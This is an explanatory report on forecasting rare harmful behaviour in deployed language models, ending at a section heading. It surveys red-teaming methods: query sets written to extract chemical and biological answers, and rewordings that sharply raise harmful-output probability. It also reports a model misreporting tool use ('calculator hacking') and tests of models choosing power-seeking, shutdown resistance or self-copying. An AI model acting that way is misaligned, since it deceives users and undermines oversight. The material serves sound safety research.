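# Forecasting harmful behaviour in deployed AI systems that are retrained

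## What does it mean to forecast harmful behaviour in a deployed system?

An AI system is deployed once people use it for real tasks. Deployed systems include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, coding agents that run commands on a programmer's computer, and image readers that help hospital radiologists. Any of them can behave harmfully. For example, a chatbot can give instructions for violence, and an agent can delete files nobody asked it to touch. Forecasting such behaviour means estimating ahead of time how often it will happen, or recognising that it is about to happen.

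Forecasts usually predict the misbehaviour rate, the share of a system's responses or conversations that show a defined harmful behaviour. At a rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, one response in 10,000 shows it. Measuring the rate requires defining the behaviour and applying that definition consistently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. A second language model, the grader, labelled the responses under fixed written instructions. The rates therefore depend partly on the grader, and a stricter one would produce higher rates from the same responses.

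Developers test their systems before release, but these tests do not settle whether a system will behave harmfully once deployed. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Controlled tests lack the variety of real use, and a language model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A fixed query therefore has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour.

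### Detection, warning and forecasting

Detection concerns harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) defines incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and understand its causes. Providers do this in layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine the interactions that the fast ones flagged, and providers periodically review stored logs for failures that real-time checks miss. People still report many incidents, including 38.3% of those in an analysis of generative-AI cloud services that the paper cites.

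A warning comes before the harm and concerns one case, such as a conversation or an agent's run. It usually comes from a monitor, an automatic check that reads a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal activations. The lead time is the time between the warning and the harm. If a monitor flags a conversation two turns before the harmful reply, the lead time may be under a minute. Software can end the conversation in that time, but a human reviewer probably could not read it.

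A forecast of the future rate of harmful behaviour covers a whole population of replies or conversations. For example, a developer might forecast that 15 of every 100,000 replies next month will contain harassment. Developers can use such a figure to decide whether to release a model or how many human reviewers to hire, but not to identify which replies will be harmful. A monitor that catches nearly every harmful conversation still gives no estimate of how many there will be next month.

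### How far ahead a forecast reaches

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches, and there are four ways to measure it.

- Conversation length. From the first three turns of a chat, a monitor estimates whether the tenth reply will be harmful. The horizon is seven turns.
- Number of queries. A tester sends 1,000 queries and estimates what a million will produce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) belongs here: its method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of queries.
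- Calendar time. In March, a hospital estimates how often its image reader will miss a tumour in December.
- Number of updates. A developer uses the current version's record to estimate the misbehaviour rate of the next version, or of the one after that.

A forecast can cover many queries but only a short period or few model updates. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, which replays earlier real conversations with an unreleased model, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They later checked the estimates on roughly 700,000 replies. But the simulation generated only one new reply per conversation, the forecast covered one model release, and the scoring window ran from day 7 to day 21 after launch. A forecast for a hospital that runs the same frozen model for five years would cover a long period but no updates. If a developer changes its chatbot every week,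 a one-month forecast covers about four updates.

### What can change

An update is any change to the deployed system. Developers can change the model's weights (the numerical values learned in training) or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). They can also add tools, such as a web browser, or adjust the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. A looser filter raises the rate at which harmful replies reach users, even if the model generates the same replies as before.

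Retraining here means any update that changes the model's weights, from light fine-tuning to training a successor model. Several kinds of update often happen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour rates between weeks of a single deployment, changes to the system prompt during those weeks confounded the comparison.

Users also change, at times developers don't choose. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) illustrates both with hospital software. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when the average age of the population rises and the scans come from older patients. Concept drift is a change in the correct output for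 the same input. For example, a hospital may revise its diagnostic protocol so that a scan that used to count as normal now counts as a finding. For chatbots, Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits among the things that can change the mix of conversations.

Such changes may be sudden, gradual or cyclic, as Kulkarni and colleagues note, and only gradual ones look like a trend. Detecting these changes requires recent examples with known correct answers, which Rao and colleagues report are often late, expensive or missing after deployment. The standard response to a drop in performance is to retrain the model on recent data. This may well restore performance, but it is also an update, so the failures recorded earlier came from a different set of weights.

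### The steady-growth assumption

Forecasting from past records requires an assumption about how the past relates to the future. Most forecasters assume that failures accumulate at a constant or smoothly changing rate, so that they can extend the past trend. This steady-growth assumption usually takes one of three forms.

The simplest forecast assumes that every use has the same probability p of failure, independent of every other use. Over n uses, the expected number of failures is np, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000, a system that answers 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Over a million queries, the failure rate is the same, but the expected number of failures is ten and at least one is almost certain.

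A straight-line trend assumes that the rate changes by the same amount each period. If the misbehaviour rate was 10, 12 and 14 per 100,000 in January, February and March, the forecast is 16 for April and 32 for December. Forecasters often fit the line to the logarithm of the rate instead, which assumes a constant percentage change and keeps a falling forecast from dropping below zero.

Engineers who test machines or conventional software often expect failures to become steadily rarer, because each failure exposes a fault that somebody then fixes. One common curve sets the total number of failures after t hours of use at a·t^b, where a and b are fitted to the failure record and b is below 1. If b is 0.5, four times as many hours bring only twice as many failures. The curve depends on repairs mostly working and introducing few new faults.

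Retraining can break the assumptions behind all of these methods. A constant p requires the same system and the same mix of queries. The line and the curve allow for change, but only in small, regular steps. A retrained model uses its new weights for every reply, so an attempt to fix one behaviour can unintentionally alter others. Entirely new behaviours can also appear. Williams and colleagues report that "calculator hacking" appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. There would have been no earlier cases from which to draw a trend line for that behaviour.

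### How to score a forecast

The multiplicative error of a forecast is the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast. If a developer forecasts a misbehaviour rate of 10 per 100,000 and the outcome is 15, the error is 15/10, or 1.5. Overestimates and underestimates count alike. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 10 per 100,000, for which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. For rare harms, a ratio is more informative than a plain difference, because five extra cases per 100,000 are a large miss when the forecast was 10 but a trivial one when it was 1,000.

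The ratio is unusable if either rate is zero. Williams and colleagues therefore add half a case to every count and one to the number of replies, so zero cases in 100,000 replies becomes about 0.5 per 100,000.

A forecast can also miss by chance. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 and the developer checked 100,000 replies, 15 or more cases would turn up about one time in twelve, so a 1.5-fold error on that sample is weak evidence against the forecast. The same error on 700,000 replies means 105 cases where the developer expected 70, and chance alone would produce that less than one time in 10,000.

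A small error may be unimpressive if it took no forecasting skill to achieve. The natural comparison is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the next period or version will have the same misbehaviour rate as the last. If the previous version's rate was 14 per 100,000, persistence is off by a factor of only 1.07 in this example and beats the developer's forecast. If the previous rate was 45 per 100,000, persistence is off by a factor of three and the developer's forecast is much better. Persistence does well when little changes, so a fair test has to include cases where the rate changed.

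Predictions about individual conversations need other scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. If a monitor gives a conversation an 80% chance of turning harmful, the score is 0.04 if harm occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a monitor that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

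When harms are rare, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from an accurate one. If 15 replies in 100,000 are harmful, a forecaster who gives every reply a probability of zero scores 0.00015, which is nearly perfect and almost identical to the score for forecasting the true rate. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues instead used the negative log-likelihood, which is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed counts. This score heavily penalises a forecaster for giving a very low probability to something that then happens.

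AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that AUROC can make a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. For example, a monitor that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones has an AUROC of about 0.95. But if 10 conversations in 100,000 are harmful, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

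Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated monitor assigns a 20% risk to each of a large set of conversations, about 20% of them turn out harmful. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank conversations, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A good ranking is enough to choose which conversations a reviewer should read first, but estimating how many conversations will be harmful requires calibrated probabilities.

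### What a test without failures shows

Many safety tests end with no failures, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials. For n above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, hence the name "rule of three". Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper limit on their estimate of the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

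If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Over a million queries, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 harmful replies. A system whose true rate is one in 10,000 would pass all 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and then give around 100 harmful replies in the million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from language models considered safe are often rare but would still occur at the scale of a deployment. Lowering the upper limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

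The rule accounts only for sampling luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, examines two further conditions, one of which is independence. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and replies to similar prompts tend to fail or succeed together. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 526 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 0.6%.

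The other condition is that the test inputs resemble those in deployment, and violating it is more serious. If only one kind of query triggers the harmful behaviour, and that kind is common among users but absent from the test, then clean results put no limit on the rate after release, however many there are. Updating the system between the test and the release causes a similar problem, because the 3/n limit applies only to the version that was tested.

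## How well can a small test forecast rare harm at full scale if the model stays the same?

Forecasting rare harm is simplest when the model and the mix of queries stay fixed and only the number of queries grows. Even then, developers test thousands of queries before release, while a popular model answers billions. After a test with no failures, the rule of three gives only a loose upper limit on the failure rate, because it uses just a yes-or-no result for each query. Testers can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to producing harm.

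Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the elicitation probability of every test query, fit a line to the highest values, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

### Elicitation probability

A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses may have p = 0.001, and someone who sent it 1,000 times would probably get at least one harmful reply.

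The misbehaviour rate is the average of p over all queries, so different distributions of risk can give the same rate. Among 100,000 queries, the rate is one in 100,000 if every query has p = 1/100,000, and also if one query has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. In the second case, anyone who finds that one query gets the harmful reply every time.

Estimating p by sampling many replies and counting the harmful ones takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a chosen harmful sentence gives the exact probability of that sentence without sampling. The shortcut leaves out every other wording of the same information, so it understates p. In some tests they used only the probability of the sentence's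 key word, given the words before it.

### From the highest scores to a straight line

The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for p = 10^-6, −2.22 for p = 10^-4 and 0.37 for p = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. A line drawn through these scores therefore never gives a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason for expecting a line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three families of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of staying below x is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. If ε is the inner term, exp(−(x − μ)/β), then the probability of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−ε). When x is large, ε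 is small and this probability is close to ε. Its logarithm is therefore close to −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x.

Now let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score exceeds ψ. If the highest scores behave like Gumbel draws, then in the tail

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel family with an analogy. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This makes the line plausible but does not prove it, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

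Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* has log n − b in the bracket, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which builds on the method, has a plus sign instead.

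Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Substituting the formula for Q(n) gives −log p = C·n^(1/a), where C is a constant. This is a power law, so every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third in size, from 6 to 4, and it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. At 10,000 queries it is 2.67, so p is about 0.2%. At 100,000 it is 1.78, so p is about 1.7%. The fitted line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and putting these values into the misprinted formula would give 99% at 10,000 queries. A cruder forecast that subtracts 2 from the exponent at each step would give 1% at 10,000 queries and 100% at 100,000.

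In practice, a tester ranks the scores from a single set of m test queries, treats the i-th highest as the score that about i in m queries reach, and fits the line to the ten highest by ordinary least squares. The fit excludes the lower scores because the argument for a straight line applies only to the tail, but a line through ten points is sensitive to chance. With 1,000 test queries, these ten points cover only the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, so a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by a further factor of 100, to one in 100,000.

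### Three measures of risk

The same line yields forecasts of three quantities.

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. The forecast is the probability that corresponds to Q(n), such as the 1.7% for 100,000 queries above.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. The forecaster finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. In the example, the line reaches a threshold of 10% at about 2.6 million queries, so roughly one query in 2.6 million would produce the behaviour more than 10% of the time.
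- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The forecaster simulates the n values of p, drawing common ones from the test results and rare ones from the fitted line.

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.03% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 95%.

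### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on deployments small enough to measure in full. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to extract the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

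For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten scores. They scored both methods by log error, the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of forecast and outcome. A log error of 1 corresponds to being off by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Log error of the line | Log error of the baseline | Typical multiplicative errors |
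|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 | 47 and 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 | 6 and 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 | 19 and 330 |

The line beat the baseline on all three measures, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is large. A minority of very bad forecasts probably accounts for much of it. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the outcome. If the log error of 1.7 was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

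Anthropic's summary of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives a higher figure, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value. That figure is for misuse forecasts that use 900 queries to predict risk at 90,000, whereas the 72% also includes forecasts from only 100 queries.

The size of the test affected forecast error more than the length of the extrapolation did. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the log error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. With 1,000 test queries, it stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 for deployments of up to 90,000 queries. The result at 90,000 is noisy because 100,000 queries are enough for only one such trial per question and model. For aggregate risk, the log error rose slowly, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

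The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures developers. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, while the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk.

These results all depend on the probability of one fixed sentence or key word. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the replies that contained the key word. The log error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement came from the higher probabilities in this test, which left less room for large ratios. Reusing the highest p from the test queries, much like a persistence forecast, gave a log error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. The method's advantage was clearest when the worst query had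 p below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment, a crossing it predicted in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on ordinary use, without attackers. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would need a forecast when no test prompt had pushed the probability above one half. On those questions the errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18, and the method's advantage was smaller. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it can act.

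### Where the line goes wrong

For each question about a dangerous substance, the same model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, so the test queries closely resembled the deployment queries. Real users' queries vary more. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word.

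They tested eleven open-weight models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and for every model the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. Larger models were no more predictable than small ones. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast in the median trial. These are worst cases from tests of only 44 prompts, so average errors would be smaller. Larger tests also gave inaccurate forecasts. For the smallest Qwen3 model, using a similar measure and deployments ten times the size of the test, forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

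Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to chance, curvature and missing kinds of query. Chance alone tends to make a line fitted to ten points too steep. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the average forecast is as high as the worst case one would expect from 2.7 times as many deployment queries, even when the tail is perfectly straight. Curvature can make the forecast too high if the scores level off beyond the tested range, or too low if they rise faster than the line.

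If the test misses a risky kind of query, the forecast will be too low, sometimes drastically. Suppose one query in 300 belongs to a much riskier kind. A test of 44 queries has an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the safer queries, and a better curve would not help because the test scores contain no information about the risky kind.

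### Cheaper estimates through importance sampling

More accurate forecasts also require more accurate estimates of p. Estimating p by sampling is slow when harmful replies are rare. At p = 10^-4, even 10,000 replies may well contain no harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events, to reduce the number of samples needed.

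Researchers make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies more common. They then sample replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each of them is 5,000 times more likely under the copy than under the original. In 1,000 samples, about 100 replies are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a reply. The estimate for the original model is therefore 0.02 harmful replies per 1,000, or a probability of 0.00002 per reply.

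The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every reply that the original can, but it is noisy if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the first few tokens and the original finish the reply. They choose the best settings using a tenth of the queries.

The method was tested on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of them disguised to get past the model's safety training. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^-4. The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful reply, so the lowest estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to the model Phi-4, have not been independently checked. The method also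 requires access to the model's weights and relies on a second model to judge which replies are harmful.

When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable reply, 1.6% of the requests produced harm. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% had produced harm at least once. The model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but less safe once the researchers drew more than about 1,000 replies per request.

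#### Rewording a query

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the most harmful rewording. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 0.19. These examples use the most harmful of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording raises p less.

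A low p for one wording is therefore weak evidence about a topic, because other users will ask the same thing differently. The test set has to sample wordings as well as topics. The researchers used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with p below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has p at or above that threshold is 1 − F^n. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both.

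### Training a model to be easier to forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so developers can change it by training. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model until the straight-line forecast fits the tail. At each step they split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the top test scores, and measure how far the line is from the highest deployment scores. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce that error.

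A model can also become more predictable by becoming more harmful. In an early experiment without a safeguard against this, the average squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of the harmful behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment to a query's score that would raise its risk.

The main experiment was a game in which the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. The researchers trained it on 33 passwords and tested it on 7 others, with 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts for each. Unusually effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most test sets contained none. Training for forecastability cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, and the typical forecast went from being off by a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. Ordinary safety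 training on the same prompts cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second setting, where an agent crossed a grid with traps, training for forecastability did only about as well as training for higher reward (factors of 14 and 15).

The first attempt on real user prompts failed because the models collapsed. All 12 runs, on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, lowered the forecast error, in some cases by a factor of several hundred. But the models began their replies to all 256 ordinary check prompts with the same pair of asterisks, and those whose full replies the researchers examined gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. The penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour applied to the wrong token, and the check for unwanted changes read that same token. Replies this uniform are very easy to forecast, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence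 for their method.

They later corrected the penalty and limited how far training could move the scores. The squared error on the toxic prompts then fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the training had not used. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This is the better estimate of what the technique can currently do on real prompts, but it comes from one small model and one measure of risk.

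### Why the forecast ends at the next update

The whole forecast depends on two numbers, a and b, which come from one set of weights and one mix of queries. To use them for a larger deployment, a forecaster must assume that the mix stays the same, that the tail remains straight beyond the tested range, and that every dangerous kind of query is common enough to appear in the test. Attackers break the first assumption when they adapt their queries to the model. Small shifts in ordinary use may matter too, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes of queries can be nearly identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases.

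Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations over at most about a thousandfold increase in queries. They expect the line to hold over a millionfold increase, from 1,000 test queries to a billion, but nobody could generate enough queries to check.

Even a perfect forecast over a thousandfold increase in queries would not apply to the next set of weights. More queries reveal more of the model's existing tail, but retraining can change the elicitation probability of every query, producing a different tail with a different a and b. In the password game, 200 steps of light fine-tuning lowered the highest probability of leaking one password from 0.38 to 0.000013, while barely changing the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. A forecast that was exactly right for the old weights would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 30,000 for the new ones. The training was designed to make the forecast accurate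 while changing the model as little as possible, and it penalised any rise in a prompt's risk above the original level. But the penalty covered only the passwords used in training. For this password, which was not among them, 33 of the 935 prompts became riskier, one by a factor of about 150.

Once the new version exists, a developer can run the test again on its weights and fit a new line, which takes about another thousand queries. Forecasting its rare harms before then would require a record of how the tail tends to change from version to version, and these experiments include only single comparisons of a model before and after training.

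## Can a harmful reply be predicted during a conversation?

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and forecasts look between one token and a few turns ahead. The aim is to predict whether the next reply will be harmful, ideally before the user reads it. Researchers have tried two methods, both using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One is a formula for the point where answers change from acceptable to harmful. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise activations that tend to precede harm.

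### Attention and the residual vector

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and researchers call the running total the residual vector. After the last layer, the residual vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head compares the latest vector with each earlier one by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The head converts these dot products into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the vectors. Because the weights always sum to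 1, the prompt's share of the attention tends to shrink as the text gets longer.

### The tipping-point formula

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, use this shrinking share to predict when a model's answer will turn bad. Their paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. It treats the whole model as one effective attention head and sorts text by kind of content, so a whole sentence can count as one item.

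Let A be the vector for the prompt, B the vector for desirable answers and D the vector for undesirable ones. For the prompt "Is the Earth flat?", B represents statements that the Earth is round and D represents statements that it is flat. The researchers calculate B by running six desirable phrases through the model and averaging the vectors from its second-to-last layer. They calculate D the same way from six undesirable phrases.

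At each step the head forms a weighted average, c, of everything said so far. The next item is of whichever kind has the larger dot product with c. If A·D is larger than A·B, the answer is undesirable from the start. Otherwise it starts out desirable, and each new B item pulls c towards B. This is dangerous only if B·D is larger than B·B, which can happen when D is a longer vector than B. Each acceptable sentence then brings the undesirable answer closer. The number of desirable items before the first undesirable one is

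n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × exp((A·B − B·B)/T),

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the prompt favours the desirable answer, and the bottom measures how much each desirable item favours the undesirable one. The exponential is the attention that the prompt receives relative to a B item, and T is a constant set by the size of the attention head. If the answer starts out desirable and B·D is smaller than B·B, it never tips.

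Take A = (1, −0.9), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.5). Then A·B = 1, A·D = 0.65, B·B = 1 and B·D = 1.1. The exponential equals 1, so every item gets the same attention, and n* = 0.35/0.1 = 3.5, which rounds up to 4. Working through the steps one at a time gives the same result:

| Desirable items so far | c·B | c·D | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.65 | desirable |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | desirable |
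| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | desirable |
| 3 | 1 | 0.988 | desirable |
| 4 | 1 | 1.01 | undesirable |

The answer becomes undesirable once the prompt's share of the attention drops below 22%. This happens after the fourth desirable item, when the share falls from 25% to 20%. The answer then stays undesirable because D·D (1.46) is larger than D·B (1.1).

In a longer conversation, every earlier item adds a term to the top of the fraction. If the user in this example had also written a message C with C·B = 1 and C·D = 1.2, n* would fall from 4 to 2. Earlier questions can therefore change the answer to a later one. Johnson and Huo asked GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in different orders. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the model's answers were acceptable when the vaccine question came first and worrying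 when it came last.

### From one attention head to many layers

Johnson and Huo (2025) first derived the formula for a single attention head in isolation, in their April preprint *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, and checked it on made-up vectors. The formula and a simulation of the head both gave n* = 10, but they were guaranteed to agree because the formula follows exactly from the equations that the simulation solves. Johnson and Huo did not test a real language model.

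In August 2025, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) argued that a model's many layers can amplify the shift. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) returned to the single effective head. The February 2026 preprint of the *Patterns* paper reported the first tests on several real models.

In July, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extended the model to multiple layers. The answer still tips when the prompt's share falls below a threshold, as in the 22% example. But each layer in this version mixes some of the prompt back in, so extra layers delay the tipping, up to a limit. Huo and Johnson acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head picture.

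### How well the formula did on real models

The fullest test is in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a preprint from May. It covers seven open models: two versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and two OPT models from Meta. Six have 124 million to 410 million parameters, and the seventh, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion. Each model received three loaded questions ("Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?") and always generated the most probable next token.

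A prediction counted as correct if it put the case in the right class, immediate or delayed. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. Among press reports on the *Patterns* paper, the magazine Nautilus also gives 19 of 21, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 of 19. Both figures appear in Johnson and Huo's May preprint. The smaller count leaves out two cases in which the two dot products were nearly equal, one predicted correctly and the other incorrectly.

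Both figures make the formula look more useful than the test can show. Most of the answers tipped immediately, so a forecaster could score well by always saying "immediate". Johnson and Huo report that this rule gets 13 of 18 cases right on the six smaller models, while the formula gets 16. The other five cases were delayed, and only in those could a warning come several sentences ahead. The 18 cases also came from three questions and three families of related models, so they are not independent.

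The outcome measure was not independent of the forecast either. After the model had written one token, the researchers predicted "immediate" if the text so far had a larger dot product with D than with B. They then recorded the answer as having tipped at the first token where the same comparison favoured D. A high score therefore partly reflects the use of the same comparison for both the forecast and the outcome.

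As a check on the meaning of the text, the language model Claude labelled each sentence written by the six smaller models, and human labels agreed with Claude's. The sentence labels matched the token-level measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words as the undesirable answer, so its vector is nearly the same.

### Does the formula apply to commercial chatbots?

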